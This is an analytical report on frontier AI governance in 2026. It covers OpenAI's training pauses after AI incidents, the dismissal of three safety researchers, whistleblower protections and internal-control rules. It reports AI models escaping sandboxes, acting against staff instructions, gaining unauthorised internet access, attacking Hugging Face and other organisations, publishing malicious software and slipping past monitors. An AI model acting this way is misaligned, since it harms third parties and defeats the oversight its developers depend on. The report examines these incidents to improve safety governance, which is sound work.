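| Work stopped | What triggered it | What had to happen first | When work restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of one long-running model | The model evaded restrictions and acted without permission | New tests, better training and monitoring of whole sessions | Several weeks before 20 July, with limited access |
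| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | More secure research environments and wider monitoring | After two weeks, by 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same two developments | New safety and security requirements, with smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment | 28 August |
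| Training and internal use of the most capable models | A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access | Attempts by other agents to escape, then repairs and better shutdown systems | 1 October, after 11 days |

As with the release of Astra, OpenAI doesn't name anyone who made these decisions. According to the technical report, OpenAI's established safety governance bodies reviewed the investigation and repairs, but the report doesn't state that they ordered a stop. OpenAI plans to clarify who may pause work and who may approve a restart, which suggests this wasn't clear enough in July.

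#### The internal model

The earliest stop came before the attack on Hugging Face and involved an OpenAI model built to work on hard problems for very long periods. A small group of staff was using the model, and in one test they told it to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then published the results on GitHub, following the test's own instructions, which conflicted with the staff's. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the work and started using it.

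OpenAI suspended the model after this and similar incidents, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It then built a monitor that looks at a whole session, because actions that each seem harmless can be part of a harmful plan. Staff tested the new safeguards by replaying some of the earlier incidents. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. It failed only because it timed out, so I would not have called it minor.

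In this case, people noticed a problem during limited use, stopped the model, and tested the fixes before letting staff use it again. But OpenAI did not apply the lesson widely enough. Even after one of its models had escaped from a sandbox, OpenAI ran ExploitGym in July without chain-of-thought monitoring. It published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the same day it discovered that other agents had attacked Hugging Face.

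The new monitor can pause a session, but the user then decides whether to continue. This is reasonable for false alarms, since the user knows what the model was supposed to be doing. But it also leaves the decision to the person whose work the monitor interrupted. OpenAI could let users dismiss minor alerts and require someone outside their team to approve restarting after a serious one.

#### Containing the July incident

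OpenAI began halting ExploitGym runs on 19 July but did not fully block the test until the next day. It also paused any use of its frontier models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet through tools, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the family of research models behind the attack had been shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert and six days after staff first reported that everything was off, OpenAI shut down another version from the same family that was still running. This version had little traffic, so it may not have posed much danger, but OpenAI evidently lacked a complete list of what it was running.

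OpenAI's later Control Room service, which can quickly cut a job off from its model, would have helped. A complete register of versions would also have helped, because responders can switch off only the versions they know about.

#### The August pause and the largest run

OpenAI used the two-week pause to strengthen its research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend its monitoring, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer products and some other research continued.

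OpenAI has not published the total cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing power it used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The estimate excludes the engineers' time and the delay to new models, which may well have cost more.

OpenAI chose to move safety and alignment research to the new, more secure systems first. This order was sensible because stopping everything at once also stops the work that could show when it is safe to start again.

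The largest run stayed on hold for longer. On 18 August, OpenAI said that it first wanted to assess how models behaved in smaller runs, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August. OpenAI announced the restart on 1 September and said that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experiments at that time.

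OpenAI published encouraging alignment results for Astra in the same post. But it had not said in advance what results would be good enough to restart the largest run, so outsiders can't tell whether the run met a fixed standard or executives decided they had waited long enough. A published threshold would also have given the safety staff something to point to if anyone pressed them to restart early.

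#### The September pause

In September, OpenAI stopped much more work over an apparently smaller incident. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI says it contained the problem. The company then paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models.

Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, reaching the live internet and communicating with agents that should have been isolated from them. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, tightened its network restrictions and improved its shutdown systems. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

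Testing whether agents could escape was a better condition for restarting than waiting a fixed number of days, because a failed test would require more work. But OpenAI designed the test and judged the result. It found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether an agent that tried harder could find a more difficult one.

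The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood reported that their pilot review earlier in 2026 had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

### Anthropic's breaches

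On 30 July 2026, soon after the announcement of OpenAI's break-ins, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Anthropic disclosed the breaches nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, and that news may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Either Anthropic's monitoring was too weak and it took about three months to notice the earliest breach, or it noticed sooner and was too slow to tell the public.

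Anthropic described its response in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company halted external cyber evaluations and paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

Anthropic's training pause depended on how risky a setting was, while OpenAI's in August depended mainly on which models it was training. Anthropic's approach is less disruptive because the same model can keep learning in safer settings. But it requires staff to know which settings are risky. The breaches happened in evaluations that someone had set up wrongly, and a team that believes its sandbox is sealed may not classify it as risky.

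Halting cyber evaluations also has a drawback for safety, because a company that stops testing what its models can do has less evidence when it decides whether to release them. A pause of a few weeks still seems reasonable, especially when the tests themselves have caused the harm.

### Who noticed, and who could have stopped it

OpenAI's staff and tools detected the long-running model's escape and the early messages between agents. Hugging Face, which could see the damage, detected the break-in. OpenAI read Hugging Face's announcement on or before 17 July but didn't connect it with its own agents until three days later. California alleges that third parties also found some of the later attacks by OpenAI's agents. A developer should therefore make it easy for outsiders to report strange activity, and should compare those reports with its own logs.

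The August pauses show that OpenAI would give up weeks of expensive training once the damage was public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign and argued that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than pausing for a fixed period. The article also lists several safety leaders who had recently left OpenAI, including Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025. People with their experience would normally help decide how much time is enough.

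The decision in June was probably harder. The on-call staff knew that stopping the test would interrupt their colleagues' work, and nobody outside the company had complained yet. If they stopped it and the agents turned out to be harmless, they would have had to explain the delay, whereas nobody would have questioned them for letting the test continue if nothing happened.

OpenAI's new 30-minute rule should make it easier for responders to defend stopping work, because they can say they were following instructions. An internal auditor could strengthen the rule by reviewing the alerts after which staff let work continue, as well as those after which they stopped it. The June alert would have been among those reviewed, and OpenAI had two weeks to find it before the agents reached Hugging Face.

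## Three dismissals at OpenAI and the protection of staff who raise concerns

A developer can enforce its safety policy only if employees report what they see, but it also has secrets to protect and can dismiss people who mishandle them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext, and two of them say OpenAI objected to their contact with outside safety organisations.

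### The leak investigation

The background to the dismissals is an argument about the future of chain-of-thought monitoring, which works only while models write down their reasoning. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging developers to preserve this monitoring.

In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, had OpenAI's authorisation to speak to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help. Korbak says he wrote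 to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

According to a *Wall Street Journal* report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff then called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

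### Two explanations

OpenAI's research leaders defended the dismissals in a note on 9 October, which Financial Express reproduces. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described. They said the company forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it hadn't approved Signal, but that using the app wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

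Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by the Indian Express (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property.

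Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake because her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own, and that she told the executive immediately. All three deny being The Information's source or sharing confidential information with outsiders. Greenblatt also denies leaking to the site.

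There is some evidence for each side. OpenAI had a plausible reason to investigate, and an investigator cannot confirm or rule out a leak when messages delete themselves. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI had also tolerated a lot of open criticism. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad he could say so. Wang had signed a petition to slow AI development, but more than a thousand other employees of leading AI companies had signed it too, so her signature alone probably doesn't explain her dismissal.

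OpenAI's public explanation of Wang's case is hard to follow. Its spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it must have objected to something else, but it hasn't said what.

Both sides may also be sincere. OpenAI may regard the contacts with outsiders as a serious breach, while Korbak and Balesni regard them as safety work that the company had asked for or allowed. According to their letter to OpenAI, the company was developing its policies in real time during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, what the rules allowed in August matters a great deal.

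OpenAI has not identified the information, the rule or the further breach. thezvi, who is sceptical of the company, accepts that it may have legal and ethical reasons for keeping quiet about former employees. An independent investigator could examine the evidence without publishing it, and would want:

- the policies in force that summer, and the exact terms on which OpenAI authorised Balesni to talk to Greenblatt
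- the surviving messages, to compare with the details in The Information's article
- the treatment of other staff who used Signal or opened an email by mistake
- records of who decided on the dismissals, when, and whether they discussed the researchers' criticism

How OpenAI treated other staff could be the most revealing evidence. Its explanation would look like a pretext if it kept less outspoken colleagues who had done the same things, and would be much stronger if it had dismissed people with no record of criticism for similar conduct. The deleted messages may be unrecoverable, so even a careful investigator might never learn everything that passed between the researchers and Greenblatt.

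### What the researchers asked for

On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its public commitment to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to let its safety researchers keep talking openly with outside experts. They also wanted clear rules for working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

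OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations, but as thezvi points out, it would have said so whether or not it meant it. The request for clear rules is a better test of its sincerity, because staff can see whether the company has written them. Anthropic offered an example in October, when it told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). A similar rule at OpenAI would have covered the subject of the suspected leak.

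Korbak told the *Journal* that his former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable, because when a company won't reveal what the employees it dismissed did wrong, the remaining staff can't tell what to avoid and are safest saying less to everyone.

Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", Common Dreams reported in *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Later in October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

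Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three researchers nonetheless think the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Wang also worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Assessors with excellent access to documents would still miss whatever staff were unwilling to mention.

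### The 2024 dispute

OpenAI had faced similar accusations before. In April 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He has also said that OpenAI really dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board.

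A dispute over what departing employees could say about OpenAI drew wider attention that spring. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later told the *New York Times* about Microsoft's test in India, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

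In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

### What California's SB 53 protects

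California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses that second complaint by protecting some employees who report a severe danger even if nobody has broken a law. FindLaw reproduces the text from the state's Labor Code.

The new protection applies to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds this definition unclear, because it could include everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. The three OpenAI researchers probably fit the definition. Other employees can still rely on an older California law when they report a violation of law, including a violation of SB 53 itself. Contractors have neither protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the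 removal of contractors among the changes to the bill.

A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Because large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, an employee who reports a breach of the safety policy may also be reporting a breach of the law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the problem exists.

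Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's July break-in. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. To report the June alert to the state, an employee would have had to argue that it pointed to a far greater danger or that OpenAI was breaking its published framework.

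The law also limits protection to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not use a policy or contract to block those reports. SB 53 does not cover reports to journalists or the public, so it would not have settled Kokotajlo's dispute. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress either.

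Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Each month, they must tell the person who made a report how the investigation is going and what they have done in response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't require this, so the law adds a duty for reports made through the channel. Developers don't have to share a report or their response to it with an officer or director accused in the report, but the law doesn't expressly forbid them from telling that person.

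An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but the protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee with a sincere suspicion and little evidence can therefore properly file an anonymous report, yet she may have no claim under SB 53 if managers work out who she is and punish her. LawAI thinks companies will often be able to identify the reporter, and the law doesn't explicitly bar them from trying.

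An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must show that her protected report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. The court can also grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's action would deter other employees from using their rights. But the company can still dismiss her for unrelated conduct.

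The shift in the burden of proof matters because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protections, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but in a lawsuit under SB 53 the company would have to produce its evidence once she had shown that a protected report played a part in her dismissal. The threat of a lawsuit probably deters large developers more than the state's penalty, which is at most $10,000 per violation.

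### A researcher who talks to an outside assessor

Suppose a researcher at a large developer finds that a new model often leaves important steps out of its written reasoning, so the company's monitors miss some attempts at sabotage. On Monday she tells her manager, and on Tuesday she sends the same results over Signal to an outside assessor examining the company's safeguards. On Friday the company dismisses her for sharing confidential information.

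She is probably a covered employee, since monitoring is her job. It is less clear whether her concern qualifies. A weak monitor makes it easier for a model to evade control, but she would need reasonable cause to believe that this created a specific danger on the scale the law requires. Her case would be stronger if the company was not doing the monitoring its published framework promised, because she could then report a violation.

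Her manager is a protected recipient, but the assessor probably isn't, because the assessor works for another organisation and has no authority over her. She could argue that someone with employee-like access and a mandate to investigate is effectively a colleague. LawAI thinks a court might treat a full-time, long-term contractor as an employee, but it would be harder to make that argument for an assessor on METR's payroll.

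The outcome would therefore depend on why the company dismissed her. If she could show that Monday's report contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed her for Tuesday's message alone. Its case would be stronger if it had enforced a written ban on Signal against other people, and weaker if there were evidence that her colleagues regularly used Signal with the same assessor and kept their jobs.

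Balesni could try a similar argument, since he says he took his proposal to a board member and a senior executive. But he was warning about designs that might make future models harder to monitor, and a court might not consider that a specific and substantial danger.

Clear permission would protect such a researcher better than SB 53 does. If the assessor's contract or the company's policy listed what staff could share and through which channels, she could check before sending anything. The company could also more easily discipline someone who had plainly ignored the list.

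A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend protection to independent contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### The reporting policies that companies publish

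Employees also need to know how their own company will handle a report. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (December 2025) compared what six developers had made public.

| Company | Published reporting policy | Public commitment to check how well it works |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since October 2024 | None by December 2025 |
| Anthropic | Yes, since December 2025, but only for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes, through monitoring and internal and outside reviews |
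| Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral | No, or only fragments | None by December 2025 |

OpenAI published its policy after the disputes of 2024, while AIWI credits Anthropic with publishing its own without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. Publishing a policy lets outsiders criticise it and employees read the rules before they need them, without asking a manager. But a company with a good written policy may still treat people badly when they use it.

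AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. In 2021, about 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, and people who had done so made up 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented. Internal reporters would make up most of these cases anyway because internal reporting is so common. But if 75% were typical of all whistleblowers, those who went to their employer first would suffer retaliation at about six times the rate of the others. A higher rate is plausible because an employer can hardly retaliate against someone it doesn't know has reported, but the estimate is rough because the two figures describe different groups.

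AIWI wants companies to track how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, and how often the people who make them suffer retaliation. Anthropic has informally released some information on the use of its channel. If OpenAI published quarterly totals, a sharp fall after October 2026 would support Korbak's claim that his former colleagues are afraid to speak, though it could also mean they had found fewer problems.

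## Laws and the White House accord on internal controls

California's SB 53 protects some employees who report that their company has broken its safety policy. It also makes following the policy a legal duty, so a team that skips a promised review can expose the company to a civil penalty. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. A European Union code of practice describes who inside a developer should do what. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls at the White House in September 2026.

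These rules differ a lot in how much they prescribe. The European code comes close to calling for the three lines model, while a developer in California can largely design its own checks.

### The four responsibilities in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help these companies comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the part on severe risks. The independent experts who led its drafting assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

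Under Commitment 8, a company that signs the Code must assign four responsibilities. The Code also describes an arrangement that it presumes to be good enough:

- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- The executives who run research or products own the risk, along with the managers below them.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work.
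- Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the whole process is adequate.

Apart from the board, these roles are the three lines under other names. Risk owners are the first line, the monitoring executive leads the second, and the person giving assurance belongs to the third. The monitoring executive must not also be responsible for research or product development, so a research director could not hold that role. Oddly, the Code has no such rule for the person giving assurance, although Schuett's case for internal audit depends on that person's independence.

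A company can organise itself differently if it can show that it has still defined responsibilities clearly. The Code asks for an internal audit function "or equivalent", with outside assurance "as appropriate". Gomez and colleagues point out that this leaves companies free to decide how to structure the function and whom to hire for it.

The Code says people with these responsibilities must also have suitable resources, including staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Computing power belongs on the list because evaluators need it to test a model and have to compete with researchers for it. The Code sets no amounts, but it requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation. This may help a safety team that is short of computing power, but it would have done little at Wells Fargo, where auditors had plenty of hours and spent them on the wrong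 tests.

The last part of Commitment 8 lists signs of a healthy culture, as examples, not requirements. They include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and a record of acting on internal reports. Boeing's experience shows that a company can run such a survey and still not address the problem.

The four responsibilities apply to duties set out elsewhere in the Code. A company may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risk is acceptable. At least once a year, it must assess whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework, listing each failure and the reason. If there is a risk of further failures, it must make a plan to prevent them. It must also keep track of key decisions about risk and be ready to show them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises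 these models. This resembles the decision register that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, but the Code does not require companies to record who objected.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show they comply with the AI Act in other ways. A company that never signed has to use one of these to persuade the AI Office. A signatory that neglects Commitment 8 hasn't automatically broken the Act, but it has lost its simplest way of showing that it complies.

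The Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can demand information, examine a model or order a recall. Under Article 101, it can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Using these powers well takes expert staff, and when the Code came out, the experts who led its drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

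### California's duty to follow your own policy

The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection of unreleased model weights, use of outside assessors, and the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out the rest.

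The law doesn't define those practices or require a safety officer, board committee or internal audit function. A company could describe anything from an audit department that reports to the board to a monthly meeting of managers.

A company has to follow the framework it publishes. Suppose a developer's framework requires a named officer to approve every model before large-scale internal use, and a team starts using a model without that approval. Before 2026, this was a matter for the team's manager. Now California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is, because the company failed to comply with its own framework. If the company then publishes a statement that it followed the framework, it may have committed a further violation, because the law forbids materially false statements about compliance.

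The rule on false statements exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This gives executives a practical reason to want internal audit, because an executive who had relied on an auditor's report would find it easier to show that a statement was reasonable than one who had only asked the team.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, and the share is smaller for larger developers. The total could be higher if a company broke the same rule many times, but the law has no rule for counting violations. A team that skipped the required approval for 100 model changes might have committed one violation or 100.

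A company can also change the rules in its framework, but it must publish any "material modification" and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the law doesn't define "material modification". The 30 days run from the change itself, so a company can relax a requirement before explaining why.

Only the attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, can sue for these penalties.

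### New York's register and Illinois's audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, its requirements for safety frameworks are nearly the same as those in California's law, but it does not protect whistleblowers. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must also register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew their registration every two years. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office put the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

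Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, follows the same template as the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but also requires outside audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

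The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that will have 90 days to hire an auditor. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest. They must also judge whether the company has substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls.

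That assessment covers how far the company has empowered the senior staff responsible for compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). This could be the most useful part of the audit. An auditor could ask a safety officer to describe the last time an executive overruled her, and then look for the record. If the officer had never refused anything, or had been overruled every time she did, the developer would need to explain why in a report that outsiders will read.

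The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send both to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 30 days. It must also keep the unredacted version, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). Investigators could therefore ask for the full text later.

The audits have predictable weaknesses. The company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient. The "substantial" compliance standard also lets the auditor overlook breaches it considers minor. An annual audit is easy to prepare for, and Aobdia found that audit partners put extra effort into the work they expected inspectors to examine. Even so, no other instrument discussed here legally requires a regular outside check on whether a developer follows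 its own policy. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine describes a two-page document, one page of which is signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers:

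1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it could hack or enter other systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company fixes the problems

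The controls are mostly first-line work, since the teams that train and release models would operate them. The internal team is part of the second line if it belongs to the safety department and answers to executives, but it is internal audit, the third line, if it is independent of management and reports to the board. The accord seems to refer to internal audit, because the board committee is supposed to hear from "internal and external auditors", but a company could probably satisfy the wording with either kind of team. The outside auditor and the board committee are outside the three lines and oversee them.

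The accord has no clear equivalent of the EU Code's monitoring executive, who supports and challenges the teams while they work and does not run research or products. A company could therefore have controls and a team that inspects them, but nobody whose job is to object before a bad decision is made.

The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise the companies. The National Law Review adds that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what auditors should test, or whether anyone must publish the results. It also sets no procedure for the board committee to follow when an auditor finds a serious problem.

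The signatories committed to an internal audit team, which was mostly missing from their 2025 safety policies. Those policies earned little or no credit for internal audit in SaferAI's ratings, so this team may require the most new work if the signatories keep their word. The accord also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. If Congress did so, it would have to settle the questions about auditors that the accord leaves open.

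The table compares the accord with the EU Code and the three state laws.

| Instrument | Internal function required | Who receives its findings | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Commitment 8 | Oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance | The board or another independent body | None under the Code; under the AI Act, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
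| California SB 53 | Governance practices that the company chooses and describes | The company decides; the state gets summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California, with an annual outside audit of the controls | The state and the public get the audit summary and a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
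| White House accord | Controls and an internal team that checks them | An independent board committee | None | Signed September 2026, not legally binding |

### Models that never leave the company

Many of the rules cover internal deployment only weakly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper finished before Illinois passed its law, examines the European rules, the laws in California and New York, and a bill in Congress. It finds that each leaves ways for a model that only staff use to escape close oversight.

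It isn't always clear that the rules apply. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models when a company places them on the market, which seems to exclude models used only within the company. But under a recital in the Act, a model also counts as being on the market once its provider has built it into an AI system and put that system into service, which can include the provider's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that this would cover most models in everyday internal use in the EU, although nobody has tested this interpretation.

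The Act may not cover the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running it in a test and never intended to release it. Under the Code, a company must send the AI Office a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July 2026, so if the Act did cover the model, the report was due by 25 July.

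Laws in California and New York require a company to review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to how many staff use the model, how long they use it, or how much of the company's research depends on it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar provision.

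Gradual changes to a model can also add up without triggering a new assessment. Suppose a developer assesses an internal model in January, then spends February training it on the company's code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model can do much more than it could when it was assessed. But the company decides which changes are large enough to require a new assessment, and it may have judged each of these too small. The EU Code ties new assessments to changes in a model's abilities, which is better than requiring them only at fixed intervals, but the developer still judges whether the abilities have changed enough.

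AI regulators also see very little, whereas nuclear regulators have inspectors on site. In California and New York, they receive a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, without the test results behind it. The summary normally comes every three months, though California lets a developer set another reasonable schedule. In the EU, a company must submit its detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, the AI Office mainly gets the general safety framework, plus a report after a serious incident. The bill in Congress would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

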